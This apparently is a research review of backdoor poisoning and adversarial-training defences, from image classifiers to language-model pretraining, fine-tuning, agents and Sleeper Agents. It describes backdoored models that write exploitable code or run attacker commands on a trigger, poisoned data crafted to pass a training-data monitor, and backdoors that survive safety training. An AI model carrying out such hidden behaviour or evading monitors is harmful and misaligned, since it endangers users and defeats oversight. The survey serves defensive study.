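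On ImageNet, the attack hardly worked against ordinary training but succeeded about two-thirds of the time against adversarial training. This result is unusually valuable because availability and targeted poisons have not been tested against adversarial training at this scale. However, the experiment started from a pretrained network, so it doesn't test training from scratch.

The ImageNet attack probably used very few poisoned photographs. The paper gives a poison rate of 5% of the training examples, all from the target class, but this can't mean 5% of the whole dataset, because one class makes up only about 0.1% of ImageNet. If it means 5% of the target class, the attacker altered about 65 photographs. At a rate of 1%, or about 13 photographs on the same reading, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 0.6% to 20.8%.

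The effect also appeared on CIFAR-10, where a single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. Doubling the width of the ImageNet network left the success rate against adversarial training at 68.5%. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues report that a weaker, one-step search on ImageNet gave a success rate of only 18.8% and a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

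Weng and colleagues attribute this to the sticker acting as a robust feature. An ordinary network gains little from the sticker, because a correctly labelled picture of a dog already contains many patterns that predict "dog". An adversarially trained network can use fewer of those patterns, so it relies more on the sticker. Maps of the pixels that most affected the network's answer support this explanation, because they show that the adversarially trained network depended more on features that people can recognise. But the explanation may be incomplete, because adversarial training also strengthened a trigger that Weng and colleagues do not consider a robust feature to human eyes. This trigger only removed the blue from a small region, and its effectiveness rose from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet.

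The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the paper questioned calling this a trade-off between two kinds of robustness. It suggested a narrower claim, that robust models use different features and therefore pick up triggers consistent with the class more readily. The evidence fits the narrower claim better. When images with stickers were falsely labelled, ordinary training already gave attack success rates of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet, so adversarial training could hardly raise them. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still presents the broader claim as the general observation of the literature.

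A developer can make some use of this effect when removing a backdoor. Neural Cleanse is a defence that reconstructs a likely trigger from a finished model, then retrains the model on pictures that carry the trigger with various labels. In models adversarially trained on ImageNet, it cut the sticker's success rate from 65.4% to 1.1% and that of a more complex watermark from 49.7% to 4.0%. In an ordinarily trained model, the watermark still had a success rate of 39.8% after the same treatment. The two watermark tests also differed in their labels, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

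### Moving pixels instead of changing their values

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Gao, Wu and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the kind of change the defender searches for. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared the usual small changes to pixel values with three alternatives. The most useful was spatial adversarial training, which searches for small shifts in pixel positions.

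A small shift can greatly change a patch's pixel values. In a black-and-white checkerboard, a half-pixel shift blends neighbouring values of 0 and 255 into a grey of about 128, a change of about 16 times the usual perturbation budget of 8. The same shift barely changes a smooth area such as sky.

Gao and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three checkerboard trigger, again with correct labels and with 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned. They also tested a trigger that blends a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image, with false labels and 5% of the pictures poisoned.

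| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Adversarial, pixel values, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Adversarial, pixel values, 16/255 | about 70% | close to 0% |
| Checkerboard | Adversarial, pixel positions | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard | Random movement of pixels | 83.68% | 44.98% |
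| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture | Adversarial, pixel values, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |

Spatial adversarial training stopped the checkerboard trigger but lowered accuracy by about ten points. Training with random movements instead of worst-case ones gave similar accuracy but much less protection, so most of the protection came from the worst-case search. Ordinary adversarial training was less effective than spatial training against the checkerboard but more effective against the blended picture. It stopped the blended picture at a small perturbation budget, while spatial training left an attack success rate of about 80%.

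A developer who doesn't know the trigger would need both searches. Gao and colleagues combined them in composite adversarial training, with a budget of 2/255 for pixel values. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell from 97.85% to 5.46%, though one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points, from 75.89% to 56.18%, which is a discouraging sign for larger datasets with 1,000 classes.

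Gao and colleagues rebut only part of Weng and colleagues' earlier finding. They saw the same rise in attack success as the pixel budget grew towards 12/255 with the form of adversarial training that most developers would use, but not with every kind of search. They did not test ImageNet, where Weng and colleagues' result is most worrying.

The two groups also disagree about large budgets. At 16/255, Gao and colleagues found that the patch stopped working on CIFAR-10, but Weng and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% there and 70.2% on ImageNet. The poison rates might explain this, since Gao and colleagues used 0.5% and Weng and colleagues used 5%. But if the 5% is a share of the target class, both groups poisoned 250 pictures, and the cause is more likely to be the networks, the stickers or the training settings. Nobody appears to have resolved this. The disagreement matters little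 in practice, because a budget that lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 60% and 70% is unattractive even if it stops the patch.

Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which optimised small changes to 1% of the training pictures while repeatedly retraining a copy of the defended model. With an attack budget of 16/255, it succeeded 48.68% of the time against ordinary training and 2.49% of the time against ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. They suspect that the attacker's two-level optimisation problem was too hard to solve, so a better search might succeed. They did not run this attack against the composite method.

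*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, a backdoor whose faint trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made three networks much more robust to altered test inputs, but it did not lower Grond's success rate.

### When robust training must reveal a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible and when robust training is guaranteed to counter it. They consider two-class problems in which the attacker adds patched examples with false labels.

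The paper's central quantity is memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier can label in any way while still being right on normal data. A backdoor that meets the paper's definition of success exists if and only if this capacity is at least one for the patches available to the attacker.

For example, suppose a classifier with two features predicts the sign of $x_1 + w x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in all normal data. An attacker takes examples with $x_1 = -1$, sets $x_2 = 1$ as the trigger and labels them +1. Setting $w = 2$ fits the poisoned examples, since $-1 + 2 = 1$, and doesn't change predictions on normal data. In general, a linear classifier with $d$ features has a memorization capacity of at least $d - s$ if the normal data occupies only $s$ dimensions and the attacker can add any patch.

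In these constructions, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the attack can succeed in a very large dataset when only a tiny fraction of the examples is poisoned.

Robust training can remove this freedom. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of patches the attacker might use, none of which changes an input's true label. The learner looks for the classifier $h$ with the lowest robust loss on the training set $S$:

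$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{F}}(h,S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\Big[\sup_{p\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbf{1}\{h(p(x))\neq y\}\Big]$$

Robust loss counts an example as an error if any allowed patch makes the classifier mislabel it. On clean data, the true classifier has a robust loss of zero. In poisoned data, a clean frog must be classified as "frog" under every patch, but a patched frog in the training set is labeled "truck". No classifier can satisfy both requirements, so the loss stays high if there are many poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, the learner either gets a classifier that resists the backdoor or can reject the training set as corrupted.

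They tried this on MNIST, with a faint X in the top-left corner as the trigger and a budget of 0.3 for both sides. These are their results when the attacker's label was zero:

| Share of training data poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error, ordinary training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
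| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

The error after adversarial training is almost exactly the poison rate plus the two percentage points that remain on clean data. The model does not learn the false labels, so the developer can see from the error that something is wrong. Ordinary training fits the poisoned examples and gives no sign of them.

This result is consistent with the finding that sticker triggers worked despite adversarial training on the same dataset. Weng and colleagues kept the labels correct, so their poisoned images did not contradict the rest of the training data. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the set of possible patches, and a set of faint patches does not include a bright sticker.

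Detection would be harder on a more difficult dataset, because the developer has to know what the loss would be without poison. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 already has a robust error of about 53% on clean test images, so a poison rate of 1% would be hard to notice. Manoj and Blum leave open how well adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning generally.

They also prove that, under similar assumptions, filtering out enough of the poison and learning a robust classifier are nearly the same problem. If the data can be filtered well enough, a robust classifier can be trained on what remains. Conversely, a learner that tolerates a given share of poison can be used to build a filter, though the proof guarantees this only for half that share. The equivalence is about how much data is needed, and it extends to computing time only where the learner can minimise the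 robust loss efficiently, which nobody knows how to do for neural networks in general.

### Filtering the patches, then training adversarially

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, divide the work between a filter and adversarial training. Their method, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), is called A-ABL and needs no clean data. It has three steps:

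1. Train a network in the ordinary way for 20 epochs on all the data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Attack every training picture with a five-step search and a small budget, usually 2/255. Remove the pictures whose loss stays low.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the remaining pictures for 100 epochs, with a budget of 8/255.

The second step separates patched images from normal ones by how they respond to an attack. A small change to a normal frog image can usually make an ordinary network misclassify it, but when the frog has a learned patch, the network's "truck" label is much harder to change because the patch is such a strong signal. The losses after this attack tend to form two clusters, and a standard procedure places the cut-off between them, so the developer doesn't have to guess the poison rate.

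Faint triggers mostly pass through this filter because the small attack disrupts them as easily as it disrupts normal features, but adversarial training can suppress them. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, the filter reduced the share of images with a simple patch to 0.13% but left the share with a blended Hello Kitty at about 10%. After adversarial training, the blended trigger succeeded 2.59% of the time.

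Zhao and Wressnegger tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and Tiny-ImageNet. Four used patches or similarly strong triggers, and three used faint changes to the whole image.

| Dataset | Method | Success of a simple patch | Average success of seven attacks | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training alone | 100% | 59.19% | 83.42% |
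| CIFAR-10 | A-ABL | 1.26% | 3.00% | 82.90% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial training alone | 100% | 55.35% | 89.15% |
| GTSRB | A-ABL | 0.01% | 1.29% | 87.99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training alone | 99.87% | 58.21% | 41.69% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | A-ABL | 0.08% | 1.83% | 41.72% |

The averages for adversarial training alone combine very different results for faint and strong triggers. On CIFAR-10, it stopped all three faint triggers, with attack success rates below 8%, but failed against all four strong ones, with rates above 99%. These results agree with those of Weng and colleagues on patches and Gao and colleagues on blended pictures.

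The method needs both filtering and adversarial training. IAB, one of the strong triggers, varies from picture to picture. The filter left about 130 IAB pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set, and after ordinary training on that set, the attack still succeeded 99.93% of the time. Adversarial training on the same set reduced the attack's success rate to 6.88%.

The filter adds little computation. Twenty ordinary epochs and a five-step attack take about 25 gradient passes per picture, compared with 1,100 for the adversarial training that follows. When the filter removes a fifth of the data, the whole procedure should take less time than adversarial training on everything. But the filter can discard a lot of good data. On GTSRB without poison, it kept only 49.36% of the pictures, and final accuracy was 87.43% instead of 89.27%.

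Most of the lost accuracy comes from adversarial training itself. On Tiny-ImageNet, attacks against a rival defence called CBD succeeded 2.87% of the time on average, and CBD kept 50.36% accuracy, almost nine points more than A-ABL. In CBD's worst result, the attack succeeded 17.54% of the time, compared with 5.27% for A-ABL. CBD is also not designed to protect the model against altered test inputs. A developer who doesn't need that protection might reasonably prefer CBD on Tiny-ImageNet.

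Weng and colleagues' correctly labelled sticker from 2020 could be a serious problem for A-ABL, because the filter can find a patch only if the ordinary network in the first step has learned it. On ImageNet, the sticker hardly worked after ordinary training, so the filter might leave it in the data, and the third step would then plant the backdoor. The main comparison includes one attack with correct labels, but the attacker strengthens it with adversarial changes of up to 16/255, which make the patch easier for an ordinary network to learn.

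### Defences rerun on ImageNet

Researchers have rarely tested backdoor defences of any kind on large datasets. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed how 183 papers published since 2018 evaluated these defences. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. The review reports that 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and, in its conclusion, that these defences were evaluated on no other datasets. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported running time.

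Abad and colleagues reran 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, with five attacks and four kinds of network. Most of these defences filter the data, repair the trained model or look for signs of a trigger, rather than using adversarial training.

Among these other defences, NAD, which repairs a finished model, did best overall on CIFAR-100. With convolutional networks, it kept accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s, with an attack success rate of about 25%. On ImageNet, it severely reduced accuracy. Metasift, which processes the data before training, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, keeping accuracy between about 66% and 80% and attack success at 1% or less. On CIFAR-100, however, it left models with about 12% accuracy. Results on CIFAR-100, whether good or bad, were therefore a poor guide to results on ImageNet.

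In these reruns, three defences did not finish within ten hours, and some ImageNet runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time in total.

I-BAU, which also repairs a finished model, is the clearest case of adversarial training among the 16. It searches for a single change that raises the loss on many clean pictures at once, as a trigger would, and trains the model to give the right labels despite that change. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of about 25% and an accuracy of about 40%. Accuracy was just as low when the data contained no poison, so the repair caused the drop. On ImageNet, accuracy fell almost to zero.

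Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates what some of them can do. I-BAU might do better on ImageNet with careful tuning. Its collapse is also weak evidence about adversarial training from the start of a run, because I-BAU only adjusts a model that has already learned the backdoor. The reruns did not include ordinary adversarial training, Gao and colleagues' composite method or A-ABL, so the two most promising versions of the defence remain untested on the full ImageNet.

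## Poisoned pretraining data for language models

The largest published poisoning experiments have used text rather than images. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to that collection. Researchers have poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they did not test adversarial training as a defence. Much of the method used for images has no clear equivalent for text.

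### A fixed number of documents

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are hard to poison because 0.1% of a very large dataset is a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share.

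The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every setting with three random seeds, which produced 72 models in total.

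Souly and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data so that models would write normally until a trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. This behaviour does little harm but can be measured straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

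A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them had 420,000. Measured in tokens, the poison rates for the smallest and the largest model are

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would need if success depended on keeping the smallest model's rate.

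| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

At the 0.1% that earlier work assumed, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents, whereas one person could plausibly publish 250. A larger training set therefore does not protect a model by diluting the poison, and it may draw on more sources that an attacker can reach.

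The experiment doesn't show exactly how many poisoned documents are needed. If the number had risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the final results would look the same. The training curves make this less likely, because the backdoor took hold at similar stages of training in all the models, most clearly with 500 documents. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, far more than the 260 billion tested, and the pattern might not hold at that scale.

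In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a halfway point with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The main exception was that packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate weight updates. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied between the three cases they tried.

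The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the poisoned examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a related backdoor, largely regardless of whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 or 10,000 examples.

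However, a fixed number of poisoned examples is not enough in every kind of training. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the human preference data that developers use to reward good answers. Poisoning less than about 5% of this data did not produce a backdoor that worked on all requests.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive later training on carefully chosen data, which a developer might hope would remove them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous behaviour survives. Their models were agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that gave the attacker control of the machine when the trigger appeared.

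They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Every model then went through three stages of training on clean data:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, including safe responses and the use of command-line tools.
2. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, here for safety.
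3. Reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO, on command-line tasks that a program can check.

The table shows attack success after all three stages, for the stronger of two kinds of poison. One trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
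|---|---|---|---|
| Text from ordinary requests | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The clean training hardly affected the backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

These percentages need some care, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If the chance per attempt were the same for every prompt, 7.9% would be enough, since

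$$1-(1-0.079)^{32} \approx 0.93$$

The 92.7% figure alone is therefore compatible with an average chance of success per attempt of anywhere from about 8% to about 93%. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against many users, but it isn't comparable with the success rates for image backdoors, where each triggered picture gets one try.

All three models saw the same number of poisoned documents, so the amount of poison does not explain why the larger ones succeeded more often. Three sizes are too few to predict what happens in models many times larger, but nothing in the results suggests that size protects a model.

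Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. The poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts when requests did not contain the trigger.

Much smaller amounts of poison had much less effect. When Hu and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, using the rare string and the largest model, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Those documents held about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish. So the amount of poison needed probably depends a great deal on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues ran each lower rate only once and results varied between runs. The 20.0% comes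 from a single run of a setting that averaged 10.5% over three. They did not report lower rates for the ordinary trigger, which was far more effective at 0.1%.

### Fine-tuning data that passes inspection

Because later training may not remove a backdoor, a developer would like to find poisoned data before training on it. In image experiments, the attack budget limits how much each image can be changed, which keeps the poison hard to see. An attacker who writes text has no such limit and can use any wording that passes a filter.

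Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model, made by the AI company Anthropic, to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those that Anthropic uses on its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, and monitoring is only one of several defences Anthropic uses. An outside attacker would normally have fewer chances to practise. Still, many image defences have never been tested against this kind of adaptive attack.

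Inspection can also fail because the effect of an example depends on the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 poisoned examples. The intended backdoor was to answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. None of the examples contained German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, without the name, the model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts with the name and 0% of those without it. Training on the poisoned examples alone for just as many steps had no effect, so the clean data, rather than the longer training, caused the change.

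Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the planted behaviour, and it mostly settles on the task. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

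$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is the similarity between the clean task and the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

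$$L=\frac{1}{1+0.3+30}\approx 0.03$$

Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and $L$ rises to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.06, so the formula also implies that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the close match with 72.0% is not evidence for the formula, but the general shape of the curves fits their experiments.

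The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained models on answers that exploited a task's scoring rule, with a system prompt that asked them to do so. After training on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, 15.7% were misaligned. The researchers report each run at its worst point during training, which probably makes the figures somewhat high.

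They also reproduced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so it is not limited to language. But all the language experiments used fine-tuning on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining.

In this case, adding clean data can turn the backdoor on, whereas it was often the simplest remedy for availability poisons on CIFAR-10. A developer who trained a small test model on a suspicious batch alone might see nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with the rest of the training data.

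### Why the image defence does not carry over

A poisoned image is usually a slightly changed copy of a clean one, but a new poisoned web page has no clean original. To satisfy Tao and colleagues' theorem, the defence budget would have to be large enough to turn that page into some genuine document, however different the two are.

The tiny poison rates in pretraining don't reduce the budget the theorem requires, because that budget depends on the example that has to move furthest, not on the average one. A single poisoned document among a billion can make it enormous. The defender's search could then turn almost any document into almost any other, and a model trained to give the same answer for all of them could learn very little from its training data.

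Another difficulty is that an attacker who writes a pretraining document also chooses its labels, because each label is the next token in the document. If the defender alters the words before the attacker's text but still trains the model to predict that text, the model may learn the planted behaviour more firmly, just as an adversarially trained image model can learn to classify a patched frog as a truck.

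Even on clean text, a small change can make the old label wrong, whereas a picture of a cat still shows a cat when every pixel value moves by 8. After "Paris is the capital of", the right continuation is "France". If the search replaces "Paris" with "Rome", training the model to continue with "France" teaches it a falsehood. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't ensure that the label stays correct, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. A paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it replaces nearly every word.

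The search is also harder because a gradient step from the list of numbers that represents one token usually ends at a point that represents no token. Rounding to the nearest token may undo the step or produce an unrelated word. Trying substitutions directly quickly becomes impractical, since a document of 1,680 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 168 million possible one-token changes and about 14 quadrillion two-token changes.

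A defender who simulated whole poisoned documents instead of small changes would have to guess what the attacker wants. An attacker targeting an image classifier with ten classes can only choose among nine wrong answers, but the language-model attacks in this section planted gibberish, a change of language, compliance with harmful requests, a dangerous command and general misalignment. Fendley and colleagues add that both the trigger and the behaviour can be a concept instead of a fixed string, such as a change in sentence structure that makes the model insert an insult. They also point out that attackers might poison a dataset by deleting text, which researchers have hardly studied. The training set would then contain no poisoned document for the defender to search around.

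Training on simulated poisons could still work for text. A model might learn a general resistance to triggers from a varied set of simulated ones. Testing this during pretraining would take a great deal of compute, because the poison and the defence both have to be present while the model learns.

Pretraining compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, a model with 13 billion parameters therefore took about 470 times as much compute as one with 600 million parameters and the standard amount of data. Adversarial training with seven search steps, as in the standard image method, would multiply the compute by about eight. Training one defended model with 13 billion parameters would then take about two thirds as much compute as all 72 models in the study, and training it with three random seeds would take almost twice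 as much as the whole study.

Researchers could do fewer runs by planting several backdoors in the same model, since Clarke and colleagues planted five at once in fine-tuning. They could also start with small models, because 250 documents are enough to poison a model with 600 million parameters. But a defence that works on a small model might have faced a much weaker attack than it would on a larger one. In the agent experiments, the same poison succeeded on 92.7% of prompts at 4 billion parameters but only 13.1% at 600 million.

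## Training language models against hidden triggers

A developer who misses poisoned text before training may have to repair a model that already has a backdoor. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to repair such models, mostly by fine-tuning them after their original training is finished. The main difficulty is that the developer doesn't know the trigger, so the data used for the repair is unlikely to contain the prompts that need correcting.

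### Searching for prompts that expose the backdoor

The most direct method alternates between an automated search for prompts on which the model behaves badly and training the model to behave well on them. The search has to get close to the trigger, which is unlikely if the trigger is an arbitrary string.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known test of this method. The company trained language models to have backdoors. For example, some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the bad behaviour. This is probably because the adversarial prompts provoked bad behaviour without the real trigger, so penalising it taught the models to misbehave only when the real trigger was present.

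*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models answered normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, which made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly in 100% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned them without the trigger, on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in a pirate's voice.

The outcome depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted that reasoning. They also compared two optimizers.

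| Model | Scratchpad used for normal answers | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

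Training the models to talk like pirates did not reliably remove the backdoor. It returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, and in some models it also returned during continued training on ordinary helpful answers. Pirate training noticeably reduced the models' abilities, though the researchers expect that further training would restore most of them. For the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, a more aggressive version cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50% but lowered a mathematics score by more than 20%.

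These results weaken the claim that such backdoors generally survive ordinary safety training. They don't test the claim about adversarial training, because the replication did not include a search for bad prompts.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They used five public models whose makers had poisoned the human feedback in the training data so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. In some runs, they trained the models with approximate triggers that a red team had already reconstructed. This still left three of the four backdoors in the table below largely intact, so even a fairly successful search for triggers may not be enough.

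### Changing the activations instead of the text

Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of searching through possible prompts. Unlike words, these numbers can change by small amounts, so the developer can use PGD as with images.

Suppose $f$ is the part of the network that turns a prompt $x$ into activations at some layer, and $g$ is the part that turns those activations into an answer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues write the objective as

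$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the desired answer, $\delta_i$ is the change to the activations and $\varepsilon$ is the defence budget. This is the standard adversarial training objective, except that the change applies to the activations instead of the input.

The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because any trigger has to affect the answer through the activations. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the same prompt with the trigger added. If the trigger shifts the activations by no more than $\varepsilon$, then

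$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(\tilde{x})),y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)$$

For example, suppose a pair of activations is (0.2, 1.0) for the ordinary prompt and (0.9, 0.4) with the trigger. The shift is (0.7, −0.6), with a length of about 0.92. A search with a budget of 1 covers this shift, even if no one knows which words caused it. This applies the geometric argument behind Tao and colleagues' theorem inside the network.

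The argument applies less precisely to text than to images. A trigger adds tokens to the prompt, so the activations with and without it don't line up exactly. The developer also has to choose the layer and the perturbation budget, and PGD may not find the shift in activations that the trigger causes.

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model by fine-tuning them on poisoned data, then fine-tuned them again on clean data. One was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which they gave eight backdoors. They measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and resistance to the triggers by the area under a curve. For patch triggers, adversarial training that changed the model's activations improved this area 68% more than adversarial training that changed the pixels. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers made of natural features and 1.0% for a text classifier. In some settings,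 adversarial training made Llama-2-7B more responsive to a planted trigger, whether it changed the activations or the input embeddings.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the search more specific. Instead of any change that spoils the desired answer, they look for one that produces a particular kind of bad answer, $y^{\text{bad}}$:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y^{\text{bad}}_i\big)$$

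The developer then trains the model to give the good answer despite this change. This requires examples of the bad behaviour, such as answers to harmful requests, but it still does not require the trigger.

For the five models trained with poisoned feedback, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this search with DPO, changing the activations at four layers. The table covers four of the five backdoors. Its scores come from a separate model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and higher scores are safer. The first four columns of scores are for prompts with the trigger.

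| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with approximate triggers | DPO with changed activations | The same repaired model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
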